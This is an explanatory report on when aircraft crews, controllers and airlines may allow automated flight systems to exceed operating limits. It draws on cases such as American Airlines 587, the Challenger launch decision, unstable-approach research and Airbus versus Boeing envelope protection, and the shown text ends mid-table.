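# When Operators Should Let an Automated Flight System Exceed Its Limits

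## Automated flight, operating limits and the request to exceed them

Automated flight systems are the computers that steer an aircraft, plan its route, prevent dangerous manoeuvres and warn its crew of trouble. Crews use them within limits such as a maximum speed, an altitude assigned by a controller or a fuel reserve required by the airline. The systems usually stay within these limits, but occasionally one calls for an action that would exceed them. For example, a collision warning may direct the pilots to climb when their clearance keeps them level, or planning software may propose a flight with less spare fuel than company policy allows. Somebody then has to decide whether to allow the exception.

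### What the computers do

The US Federal Aviation Administration's policy document *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) treats automation as something designers apply to particular tasks rather than to a whole aircraft. It separates control automation, which controls part of the flight, as an autopilot does, from information automation, which calculates and displays information, as fuel-planning software does. A fault in control automation tends to show up in the aircraft's motion, while a calculation error can go unnoticed if the result looks plausible.

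An autopilot holds or changes the aircraft's heading, altitude or rate of climb. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, describes two linked parts. A flight director works out the control movements, and electromechanical devices called servos make them. If the pilot selects a heading of 270 degrees, the flight director compares it with the present heading and bank, then picks a direction of turn and a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. The servos then move the controls to make the turn. None of this involves judgement, so an autopilot in heading mode will hold the selected heading even if the aircraft is running out of fuel. An autothrottle controls engine thrust in a similar way.

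Pilots enter a route into the flight management system (FMS), which feeds it to the autopilot one leg at a time. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines, defines the FMS as an onboard computer system that combines inputs from other systems to help the pilot control the aircraft's lateral and vertical path. The FMS can also manage thrust and monitor fuel flow.

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, flight-control computers replace the direct mechanical linkage between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. They read the pilot's input and send electrical signals to the actuators. Because the pilot's commands pass through the computers, the computers can also limit them. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) describes the limits that the computers on its airliners enforce in "normal law", the baseline control mode. They keep the wing from reaching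 an angle to the airflow at which it would stall, and they restrict speed, pitch, bank and the vertical acceleration that the structure must bear. If the aircraft's energy gets too low, the system can increase engine thrust automatically. These protections remain after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures disable some or all of them.

An alerting system monitors for abnormal conditions and tells the crew about them. The US design rule, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and determine the right action, if there is one. The rule ranks alerts by urgency. Warnings and cautions both require immediate awareness, but the response to a caution can come a little later, while a warning requires an immediate response. In a complex failure, normally simple messages can swamp a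 crew. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, a page in an online aviation safety reference, gives the example of the Airbus A380 whose engine broke up after take-off from Singapore in 2010. The same page notes that diagnostic systems handle situations poorly when they require a departure from standard procedures. A crew may also have good reason to consider exceeding a limit in those situations.

### Who decides

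Every flight has a pilot in command. The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that person directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. In its flightpath guidance, the FAA holds that pilots are always responsible for the flightpath, and it considers the pilot flying to be controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off.

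Air traffic control, or ATC, keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are permissions to fly a particular route, altitude or approach. The eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* requires a pilot in command to follow a clearance unless the controller has amended it, an emergency exists, or the aircraft's collision avoidance system has issued an instruction to climb, descend or level off. A pilot who would prefer something else, such as a different runway, must tell the controller and cooperate, according to the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*. Responsibilities are divided this way because the controller can see surrounding traffic that the pilot mostly can't, while the pilot knows the state of the aircraft.

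In spaceflight, people on the ground make more of the decisions. A flight controller in mission control typically monitors one group of the vehicle's systems, compares the readings with flight rules that engineers and managers agreed on before launch, and recommends an action. At NASA, the flight director (a person, not the cockpit device of the same name) then makes the decision. The crew keeps some authority, especially when there is no time to consult the ground.

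The manufacturer and the airline make many decisions long before any of these people face one. In its safety framework, the FAA makes the manufacturer responsible for systems that perform their intended function, the pilot for conducting the flight safely in the conditions that arise, and the airline for supporting the pilot before and during the flight.

### The operating envelope and the limits around it

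The operating envelope is the range of speeds, loads, altitudes and other conditions within which the regulator has approved an aircraft to fly. According to Airbus, the aircraft's controllability and structural integrity may be at risk outside this envelope. Exceeding a limit does not necessarily endanger the aircraft, because designers leave a margin between the approved limit and the point at which they expect serious problems.

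EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* (2003), part of the European regulator's design code for large aeroplanes, defines maximum operating speed, for example, as a speed that pilots may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent, unless the authorities have approved a higher one for flight tests or pilot training. The manufacturer must set it far enough below the design dive speed, a higher speed used in designing the structure, that the aircraft is very unlikely to exceed the dive speed by accident. A crew that drifts slightly over the operating maximum has therefore broken a limit and used up some margin, but the aircraft has probably not reached its design dive speed.

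The manufacturer sets certified limits like these, the regulator approves them, and they appear in the Airplane Flight Manual, which contains the procedures, limitations and performance information needed to operate a given type safely (Federal Register, 1997). US law requires compliance with the manual's limitations (eCFR, *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*).

Airlines then add narrower limits of their own, for example on crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway. During certification, the manufacturer demonstrates that the aircraft can handle a certain crosswind, and the manual records the value. In a safety bulletin, EASA (2014) encouraged operators to consider publishing operational crosswind limits that reflect their own experience and conditions, such as the width and state of the runway. An airline that flies into narrow, wet runways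 might therefore set its limit well below the demonstrated value. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2006) remarked that many pilots will have met winds close to their company's limit, but few know how crosswind limits are determined. A pilot who doesn't know this can tell that a proposal would exceed the company's limit, but not how much danger that would add.

Some limits are set by regulators rather than the manufacturer or the airline. In the United States, an aircraft below 10,000 feet may not normally fly faster than 250 knots, according to Rotate Pilot's *14 CFR 91.117*, a study page that quotes the rule. An airliner flying at 260 knots at 9,000 feet breaks that rule but is well within its certified speed range. The rule is therefore a procedural limit, meaning one set by a rule, clearance or company procedure, whether or not exceeding it is physically dangerous. An aircraft whose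 minimum safe speed is above 250 knots is allowed to fly at that minimum.

People write operating limits in advance, for the conditions they can foresee. The FAA acknowledges in its framework that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside those limits, and that the pilot must then manage with whatever is available.

### Four forms of request

A request to exceed a limit is any machine output that calls for, recommends or begins an action beyond a limit while a human can still accept or refuse it. This report uses the word "request" for convenience. The FAA tells designers to avoid personifying automation because it can mislead pilots about what a system can do. That warning applies here because the output does not express a wish, and the software often has no information about the limit it is about to cross.

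The definition also requires that someone be able to refuse. The same framework calls automation "autonomous" only if it performs a task without pilot supervision and gives the pilot no means of performing it. If such automation exceeds a limit, it does so without a request.

The most urgent request to exceed a limit is an instruction to leave a clearance. For example, a controller has assigned an airliner 33,000 feet when another aircraft closes on it, and the airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issues a resolution advisory to climb. The pilots have seconds to respond, and the aircraft stays at its assigned altitude unless they act. Following the advisory takes them off the altitude the controller expects them to hold.

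The process is slower when the system must wait for a pilot's approval. Suppose a flight management system (FMS) calculates a revised descent that holds 280 knots below 10,000 feet in US airspace. It shows the change as pending, and the change takes effect only if a pilot activates it, so doing nothing amounts to refusing. Many training programmes teach a four-step routine for handling automation, which SKYbrary lists as confirm, activate, monitor and intervene. In the FAA's version for FMS entries, the pilot confirms each entry with the other pilot before activating it. The routine is good at catching typing errors. It helps less when the crew has entered everything correctly and the resulting plan still breaks a rule, because the crew must then decide whether to make an exception.

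Sometimes the automation has already begun the action, and the crew must decide whether to stop it. If pilots set an autopilot to climb at a fixed rate that the engines cannot sustain, the autopilot keeps trying to hold that rate, the speed falls, and the aircraft, in the words of the FAA handbook, "will fly itself into a stall". In a descent, the same mode can carry the aircraft past its maximum speed. The autopilot continues unless the crew intervenes, whereas a pending FMS change takes effect only if the crew confirms it. The crew therefore has to notice the problem, even though the display may show nothing more alarming than the mode they selected.

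The last form is a planning recommendation that cuts a safety margin. Say an airline's policy requires 60 minutes of reserve fuel at landing, and its planning software recommends a load that leaves 50. The aircraft is still on the ground, so there is time to challenge the recommendation. But the problem is easy to miss, because the aircraft will take off, cruise and probably land well inside its envelope, and the missing ten minutes will matter only if the weather worsens or the destination closes its runway. SKYbrary describes a further weakness of this kind of software in connection with electronic flight bags, the tablets and similar devices that pilots use for performance calculations. The device may not check whether the figures a pilot has typed are consistent, yet when it accepts them, the pilot can feel confident that they must be right.

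### Waiving a limit and overriding a machine

Waiving a limit means permitting flight beyond it on a particular occasion, while overriding a machine means stopping, disabling or taking over from the automation. The two often have opposite effects, though people confuse them because both sound like a human asserting control. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot as the speed climbs towards the maximum overrides the machine to keep within the limit. A controller who approves a faster descent that an FMS has proposed waives a limit and leaves the automation running. A crew that declines to activate the pending descent does neither. In a serious emergency a crew might do both by switching off a system and flying by hand past a limit.

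Who can waive a limit depends on whose limit it is. A controller can amend a clearance but cannot waive an aircraft's structural limits. An airline can relax its own crosswind policy but must still follow the flight manual. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command can depart from flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses that power to deviate from a clearance must notify ATC as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

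Regulators can also decide in advance when a deviation is allowed. The FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) gave pilots standing permission to deviate from a clearance in response to a TCAS resolution advisory. Until then the regulations had provided for deviations only in emergencies, and the airlines' trade association argued that crews should not have to stop during a warning to work out whether they needed to declare an emergency.

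### Nearby evidence and the mirror case

Few automated systems ask permission to exceed a limit, and very few researchers have tested how operators respond when one does. Most of the evidence comes from situations that only partly resemble a request. Collision warnings direct the crew to depart from an air traffic control clearance, but the law already permits this. Simulator experiments on how pilots treat automated advice usually test whether they follow correct or incorrect advice, with no limit involved. Both kinds of evidence can inform a judgement about requests, but neither applies fully.

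In a related case, the roles are reversed: the machine enforces a limit and the human wants to exceed it. The best-known example, described in Aviation Today (1999), is Airbus's flight-control computers, which limit the pilot to 2.5 g (two and a half times normal gravity), although the structure's 50% safety factor suggests that the aircraft could withstand about 3.8 g. Boeing's 777 instead warns the pilot and makes the controls heavier as the aircraft nears a threshold. Similarly to Airbus's computers, the Space Shuttle's engine controllers enforced a limit by shutting down an engine when a sensor reading passed a set value, unless the crew had switched that protection off.

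The reverse case, in which a pilot wants to exceed a limit that the automation enforces, is informative because it requires the same judgement about whether the limit prevents more harm than it causes in that situation. Engineers have had to build an answer into aircraft that carry passengers every day, and two leading manufacturers chose different ones. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the reasons for exceeding a limit. A pilot who pulls hard against a protection usually knows why. When an automated system requests to exceed a limit, the reason lies in its sensor readings and programming, and the operator may have only a few seconds to work it out.

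## What makes a limit protective or merely conventional

Suppose an airline requires its pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. An airliner at that point covers roughly 70 metres a second, so three extra seconds in the air use up more than 200 metres of runway. The aircraft may need that distance to stop on a short, slippery runway with a tailwind, but it hardly matters on a long, dry runway with a headwind. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, use this rule to explain why pilots take the same limit more seriously on some days than on others.

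A limit is protective if breaching it in the situation at hand would materially raise the chance of harm. It is conventional if people keep it for uniformity, convenience or habit, and breaching it in that situation would add little danger. The seven-second limit can therefore change from protective to conventional from one day to the next, even for the same crew in the same aircraft. The classification does not depend on who set the limit, and it does not determine whether a pilot may ignore it. A clearance or a company rule can be of either kind, and a pilot who exceeds a conventional limit has still broken a rule.

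### Four questions to ask of a limit

An operator can place a limit by asking:

1. Which hazard does it guard against?
2. How much margin does it leave before that hazard becomes likely?
3. What evidence set the number? It could be a calculation, a flight test, a run of accidents or a compromise in a committee.
4. Does the reason for the limit apply now?

Different people often know the hazards behind different limits. The manufacturer knows how much margin a wing has, while the controller may be the only person who knows what is flying a thousand feet above the aircraft. An operator who can't name the hazard should treat the limit as protective for now, because it may have a purpose the operator doesn't know about.

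### Structural load

At the 2.5 g limit, the structure of a 200-tonne airliner must bear 500 tonnes. Engineers call the greatest load they expect in service the limit load. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which here is 3.75 g, or 750 tonnes.

An older US rule for small aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008), requires a structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Between the two loads, the metal may bend and stay bent. A pilot who pulls 3 g has therefore probably not broken the aircraft but may have damaged it. The crew of a China Airlines 747 went well beyond 2.5 g in 1985 and still landed (see the next section).

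Designers need the gap between 2.5 and 3.75 g to cover things they can't know exactly, such as a weak batch of material, years of wear or a gust in the middle of a manoeuvre. A pilot who treats it as spare capacity doesn't know how much of it these have already used up.

Some rudder incidents show that a crew can learn little from surviving. The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), a US rule on the strength of airliner tails, describes flights on which pilots pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other. The load on the tail fin reached 1.55 times the limit load on an Interflug flight near Moscow in 1991, and 1.53 times on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The design had to withstand only 1.5 times. According to the FAA, the two aircraft escaped catastrophe only because their fins were stronger than the rules required. On an Air Canada flight in 2008, the load exceeded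 the limit by 29%, which used up more than half of the margin.

The load limit is clearly protective. It guards against structural failure, engineers have calculated the margin, and the reason for the limit applies on every flight. A pilot might still have good grounds to exceed it to avoid hitting the ground, because structural failure would then be the smaller danger.

### Manoeuvring speed and American Airlines 587

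A limit protects against the hazard its designers had in mind, but it may not protect against a closely related one. For example, engineers use a design manoeuvring speed to work out how strong the aircraft and its control surfaces must be. Many airline pilots mistakenly believed that below that speed they could move the controls in any way without risking damage.

The FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) explains that below maneuvering speed, a pilot can safely apply one full control input in one direction, about one axis. The design rules did not cover repeated full inputs in alternating directions, or full inputs about two axes at once, at any speed.

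After American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York on November 12, 2001, the first officer made five alternating full rudder inputs. The fin broke off under more than its ultimate design load, and the Airbus A300 crashed, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. US accident investigators called the inputs unnecessary and excessive. They also found that the design of the aircraft's rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme had contributed.

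Alternating rudder inputs are dangerous because of their timing. A full rudder input swings the nose to one side, so the air strikes the fin at an angle and pushes on it. If the pilot reverses the pedals at the far end of the swing, the force from the rudder adds to the force from the sideways airflow, and the next swing goes further. Manufacturers' data showed the load growing with each reversal until about the third, then rising little.

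The FAA's first remedy was to change the wording of the flight manual. One member of the public objected that the new warning against "rapid and large" alternating inputs did not specify how rapid or how large. The FAA replied that the dictionary meanings were clear enough, and that the inputs a pilot might need for take-off, landing or recovery from an upset were still safe. But the agency had surveyed airline pilots around the world in 2006 and found that many did not know they should avoid rudder reversals, even after specific training, and it came to expect that pilots would keep making them.

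The second remedy was therefore to require a stronger tail. Since 2023, the manufacturer of a new airliner type with a powered rudder has had to show that the structure can withstand a full pedal input followed by three full reversals. Airbus and Textron Aviation argued that requiring one reversal was enough because such events are so rare, and that better training would help more than extra strength. The FAA kept three because most of the known events involved several reversals and the load was still rising after the first.

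Flight 587 shows that staying inside one limit is weak evidence that a machine's request is safe. A program that checked only manoeuvring speed would not have flagged the inputs that broke the fin.

### Demonstrated crosswind

The maximum demonstrated crosswind depends on the winds that test pilots happened to meet, and they may never have tried a stronger one. Although it resembles a physical limit, it does not establish the strongest crosswind the aircraft can handle unless the flight manual lists it among the aircraft's limitations. It also does not show how quickly control deteriorates in a stronger wind.

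Suppose test pilots have demonstrated landings in a 33-knot crosswind, the airline's own limit is 30, and its planning software proposes a landing in 32. If the runway is wide and dry and the wind steady, the two knots over the airline's limit probably add little danger, since test pilots have already handled more. If the runway is wet and the wind gusty, the demonstration is much less reassuring, because tyres grip less well and a tired airline pilot is less prepared than a test pilot who has spent the week practising. In those conditions, the airline's 30-knot limit might be protective, or even too high.

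### An assigned altitude

A controller who assigns an airliner to 33,000 feet could just as well have picked 35,000, and the aircraft would have flown safely there. The number doesn't come from an engineering calculation and is about as arbitrary as the side of the road on which a country drives.

An assigned altitude is protective for the same reason as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because others rely on it being followed. The controller has cleared other aircraft to fly above and below on the assumption that this one will stay at its altitude. At airliners' cruising altitudes the usual vertical spacing is 1,000 feet, so a climb of 1,000 feet without a new clearance can use up the whole margin, however strong the wings are. The aircraft's performance data doesn't include this risk, so flight-planning software that works only from fuel burn and wind might well calculate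 correctly that a climb would save fuel, without accounting for the other traffic.

When there is no other traffic for a hundred miles, the same altitude limit adds almost nothing to safety. But the pilot usually can't be sure the sky is that empty, while the controller can look at a screen and approve a change within seconds. Breaking the limit without approval is therefore hard to justify, except when there is no time to ask. The main example is a collision warning, which a later section covers.

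### Unstable approaches

In each of these cases, an outsider can say fairly confidently when the limit is protective. Pilots and their employers disagree much more about the rules for abandoning a landing, and there is a large body of evidence on what happens when crews decide for themselves that one of these limits is merely conventional.

Airlines require an approach to be "stable" by a given height, commonly 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. The aircraft must be on the correct path, in its landing configuration, and close to its planned speed and rate of descent. If it fails any of these criteria below that height, most policies require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and usually tries again.

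Crews almost never abandon an unstable approach. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would continue about 388 of them.

The Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, ran the project to find out why. About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and according to one analysis that Blajev and Curtis cite, going around could have prevented more than 80% of those. They admit that such studies are "somewhat subjective". A stable approach does not guarantee a safe landing either. In a 16-year review of landings in which the aircraft ran off the runway, just over half had followed a stable approach.

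For the project, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. It asked them to recall their most recent unstable approach in detail, including what they had noticed, felt and discussed before deciding whether to continue or go around. About half of them had done both within the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one event or the other. Since everyone in this comparison had made both choices, it helps separate the effect of the situation from the effect of personality. However, the random assignment determined only which event a pilot recalled, and the circumstances that led to each decision still differed.

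Pilots who recalled a go-around and pilots who recalled a continued approach differed most in perceived risk. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable the instability was, the go-around group rated it 4.20 and the other group 2.36. Pilots who continued also reported a weaker gut feeling for threats, had anticipated less and had talked less with the other pilot about several of the problems. Across the whole sample, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who continued. Fatigue and confidence in flying a go-around hardly differed between the groups.

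Blajev and Curtis read this mainly as a failure of awareness. Their data suggest that conditions also played a part, because the pilots who went around had often faced worse ones. Among the randomly assigned pilots, 12% of those recalling a go-around reported a contaminated runway (one with water, snow or ice on it), compared with 6% of those who continued. The figures for poor visual reference were 19% and 10%, and for wind shear, a sudden change in wind, 20% and 13%. Some of the crews who saw less risk may have been right, but the survey can't show how many because it did not measure the objective danger of each approach.

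Most of the continued approaches ended in what the pilots called a normal landing, yet many of these pilots regretted continuing. Asked whether they should have decided differently, they averaged 4.15 out of six, compared with 1.43 for those who had gone around. Their regret suggests that not all of them saw the policy as a formality.

In an experiment within the same survey, Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013, *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*) asked 1,754 pilots when they would go around on a hypothetical approach in clear weather, with wind, runway length and braking conditions varied at random. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to go around for flying 10 knots too fast, and between 30% and 40% would have tolerated a flight path deviation larger than industry limits allow. At 500 feet, only about 10% would have accepted that deviation. These pilots treated the flight path limit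 as largely conventional at 1,000 feet but protective at 500.

Airline managers seem to have taken a similar view, though less openly. Many airlines' flight-data programmes reported an approach only when it broke two or more criteria, while the written policy required a go-around after one. Managers also knew little about what crews were doing. Those who estimated the industry's compliance rate put it at 20% on average, about seven times the true figure. A pilot who continued an unstable approach might hear nothing from the company and could reasonably conclude that managers accepted it.

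Stricter enforcement alone would have been a poor solution because go-arounds are also dangerous. A short-haul pilot flies one or two a year and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years, so crews get little practice. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running low on fuel. If the criteria are so strict that they rule out harmless approaches, following them replaces a small risk with a larger one. Pilots also learn that they need not take such criteria seriously, even when the runway is short and wet.

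Looser criteria alone would not have worked either. The 97% of unstable approaches that crews continue include the most dangerous ones, and some of those end in accidents. Smith and colleagues warned that lowering the height at which an approach must be stable could increase the risk unless crews also became more alert. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommended that airlines measure compliance, set targets, install automatic alerts and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also recommended dropping criteria that catch only low-risk approaches and leaving some room for judgement under company guidance.

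The seven-second rule was their example of how to do this. Before descending towards a long, dry runway, a crew could agree to allow ten seconds instead, if the landing distance available exceeded the distance required by a percentage the airline had set in advance. For a short, contaminated runway, the briefing would state that the limit remained seven seconds. The pilots would still be judging the conditions, but they would do so early and together, with a set margin to check.

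This research only concerns how pilots treat a limit they no longer believe in. No machine requested any of the landings studied.

### "We have broken it before and nothing happened"

A pilot who has continued fifty unstable approaches and landed normally every time has some evidence that the fifty-first will be fine. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the next approach resembles the others and whether anyone understands why they went well. NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle *Challenger* shows how this reasoning can fail.

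Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second serving as a backup. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to reach the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. On the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. As more damage appeared over the following years, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

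Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring in the Shuttle's booster joint by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal under high pressure. NASA accepted the difference as a safety margin in its reviews and let the Shuttle fly. This margin was very different from the factor of 1.5 in an airliner's structure. Airliner designers start with the loads they expect and add half as much again to cover what they don't know. Thiokol started from damage the design was never meant to suffer and showed that the ring could survive a little more. The margin was about 5%, and it relied on an erosion calculation by people who did not fully understand how the joint sealed. In April 1985, a ring in another of the booster's joints eroded by 0.171 inches.

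NASA had also formally waived a limit. Its rules required a backup for critical systems, but tests had shown that the joint could flex enough for the second O-ring to lose contact. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and the following March it waived the backup requirement. Several managers later testified that, despite the waiver, they had still expected the second ring to work in nearly all cases.

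Cold was the condition that changed. On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage, and saw no pattern. They had left out the flights without damage. Once the Commission included those, the pattern was plain:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
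| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

Thiokol's engineers had initially advised against launching below 53°F, but the Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about that advice. The Commission recorded an air temperature of 36°F when *Challenger* lifted off on January 28, 1986, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch. A booster joint leaked, the vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

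Even without the cold, the Shuttle's record would have been weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. If every flight had carried a 1-in-20 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29%. So that record is compatible with a risk that no airline would accept. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

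The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the normalization of deviance. People accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures while they did this. They held the reviews, wrote down their reasons and got the signatures, so nobody felt they were breaking a rule. Blajev and Curtis see the same process in unstable approaches, where continuing has become normal for pilots and most companies tolerate it.

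Earlier breaches can still be useful evidence, especially if someone measured how close each one came to failure, the record includes uneventful cases as well as alarming ones, and conditions now are similar to conditions then. For instance, an engineer who proposes to run an engine past a redline needs to know what happened inside it last time, not only that it kept running. American Airlines Flight 903 landed after its fin had carried more than its ultimate design load, but four years later pedal reversals tore the fin off Flight 587.

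### When following the rule is the mistake

Sidney Dekker, a researcher in human factors and safety, argued in a 2003 paper, "Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail", that operators should sometimes depart from a procedure. He described two ways people can go wrong with procedures. They can adapt a procedure in a way that fails, as happened with the O-rings, or they can stick to it in a situation its writers never foresaw and so cause or worsen an accident. Investigators can later blame them for deviating in the first case and for being inflexible in the second.

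In 1998, the pilots of Swissair Flight 111 smelled smoke off the coast of Canada and headed for Halifax. Their aircraft was above its normal maximum landing weight, so they turned away to dump fuel, and they worked through the checklists for smoke. About twenty minutes after the first smell, the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people aboard. The landing-weight limit guards against damage and long stopping distances, which are minor concerns compared with an uncontrolled fire, so the fire had made the limit close to conventional. Canadian investigators later calculated that even an immediate approach would have taken longer than the fire allowed. Ignoring the limit would therefore probably not have saved the flight, though it might have if the fire had been slightly slower.

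Dekker argued that organisations should find out why practice departs from procedure before insisting on compliance, and should train people to judge when a procedure needs adapting. Blajev and Curtis accept a version of this argument, writing that no set of rules can cover every situation and that too many rules make people cynical and disobedient.

That advice could be dangerous in an organisation like the one Vaughan described, where every new exception seemed sensible to the people making it. One safeguard is to ask whoever wants the exception what would make them refuse it next time. A crew that allows itself ten seconds on a long, dry runway can answer that rain, a tailwind or a shorter runway would put the limit back to seven. NASA nominally had an answer, since its case for flying assumed that erosion would never exceed 0.090 inches. When a ring eroded by 0.171 inches, NASA placed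 a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

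## Who has the final say: hard limits, soft limits and the pilot's emergency authority

Suppose the pilot of an Airbus A320 comes out of cloud in a steep dive and judges that only a 3 g pull will keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. US law lets the pilot exceed the 2.5 g limit in such an emergency and makes the pilot responsible for the flight. But in normal mode, the flight computers limit the pull to about 2.5 g, however far back the pilot holds the stick.

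"Authority" can mean legal permission to break a rule, the physical ability to make the aircraft break it, or responsibility for the result. The A320 pilot has the permission and the responsibility but not the ability, while the same pilot would have all three in a Boeing 777.

### The emergency rule

14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. It also allows a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action to deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". According to FAA guidance, this covers the general rules and the flight rules. The duty to obey the flight manual is one of the general rules, so the permission covers structural limits as well as clearances and speed restrictions.

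A pilot with smoke in the cabin could fly at 300 knots below 10,000 feet to land sooner, but the smoke would not justify breaking an unrelated rule. Nobody has to approve the deviation beforehand, which makes sense when the pilot has seconds to act, but any check on the pilot's judgement comes after the flight. If the FAA asks, the pilot must send a written report. When an automated system requests the deviation, the pilot still has to judge whether there is an emergency and how large a deviation it needs.

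The regulation doesn't specify how a manufacturer must design the controls, but Ron Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, used it to argue that pilots should be able to fly past any limit in an emergency. Rogers was an A320 captain and chaired a design committee at the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union. Legal permission to exceed a limit doesn't establish that the aircraft must make it possible, because the law also permits a pilot to climb faster than the engines can manage. Rogers therefore had to show that designers do harm when they withhold performance the aircraft has.

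### The same pull in two aircraft

Imagine that a ground proximity warning sounds in an Airbus A330 in normal law. The pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward and pulls the sidestick all the way back. The aircraft then responds in this order:

1. The computers retract the speed brakes if they are out.
2. They raise the nose quickly, treating the full pull as a demand for the most the limits allow.
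3. They stop increasing the pull at whichever limit comes first. At low speed this is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing would stall before it could produce 2.5 g. At high speed it is the load limit, which is 2.5 g, or 2 g with the flaps extended.
4. They hold the aircraft near that limit for as long as the pilot keeps the stick back.

In Boeing's procedure for the 777, as Rogers described it, the pilot applies full thrust, retracts the speed brakes by hand and pulls briskly towards 20 degrees nose-up. As the aircraft approaches a stall, the control column gets heavier, a marker on the display shows how far the nose can safely rise, and then the column shakes. The pilot should hold the nose at that point. Pulling harder can stall the aircraft or exceed 2.5 g, and under some loadings the wing can produce more than 4 g. The heavier column is the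 pilot's only cue that the load has passed 2.5 g. The pilot can also remove all the flight computers' protections with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, so that the column commands the control surfaces directly.

The limits that the A330's computers enforce depend on which control law is active. After certain combinations of failures, the computers drop to alternate law, which keeps the load limit but replaces the stall protection with warnings and a gentle nose-down tendency that the pilot can overpower. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, and the load limit is removed too. In either law, a full pull that would be safe in normal law can stall the aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an A330. The computers dropped to alternate law, and the crew held the nose up until the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic.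 The stall protection is therefore a hard limit only in normal law, and a pilot who relies on it or on the load limit has to know which law is active.

### The case for hard limits

A typical airline pilot might rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career, according to Aviation Today. When a terrain warning sounds, that pilot may be startled and have only a few seconds to react. Without protections, the pilot has to pull hard enough to miss the ground but gently enough not to stall or break the aircraft, and has probably never practised anything close to the limit in a real airliner. Hard limits let the pilot pull the stick fully back and leave the fine adjustment to the computers.

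After an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali in 1995, Colombian investigators calculated that the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point where it first struck if the pilots had held the nose exactly at the angle where the stall warning began during the escape maneuver. Rogers, a critic of hard limits, acknowledged that a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference, since few people can hold that angle by hand.

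His committee also produced some of the best evidence for Airbus's design. Its pilots flew simulated terrain escapes in an A330-200 and a 777-300, starting each from a descent of 1,500 feet a minute. They compared a gradual pull, like the one airlines taught for older aircraft, with a much faster one. With flaps and landing gear up, the results were:

| Aircraft and speed | Pull | Load | Height lost | Time below starting height |
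|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, 250 knots | Gradual | 1.76 g | 68 feet | 5.7 seconds |
| A330, 250 knots | Full back stick | 1.83 g | 40 feet | 3.4 seconds |
| 777, 300 knots | Gradual | 1.8 g | 80 feet | 4.7 seconds |
| 777, 300 knots | Fast | 2.25 g | 60 feet | 3.1 seconds |

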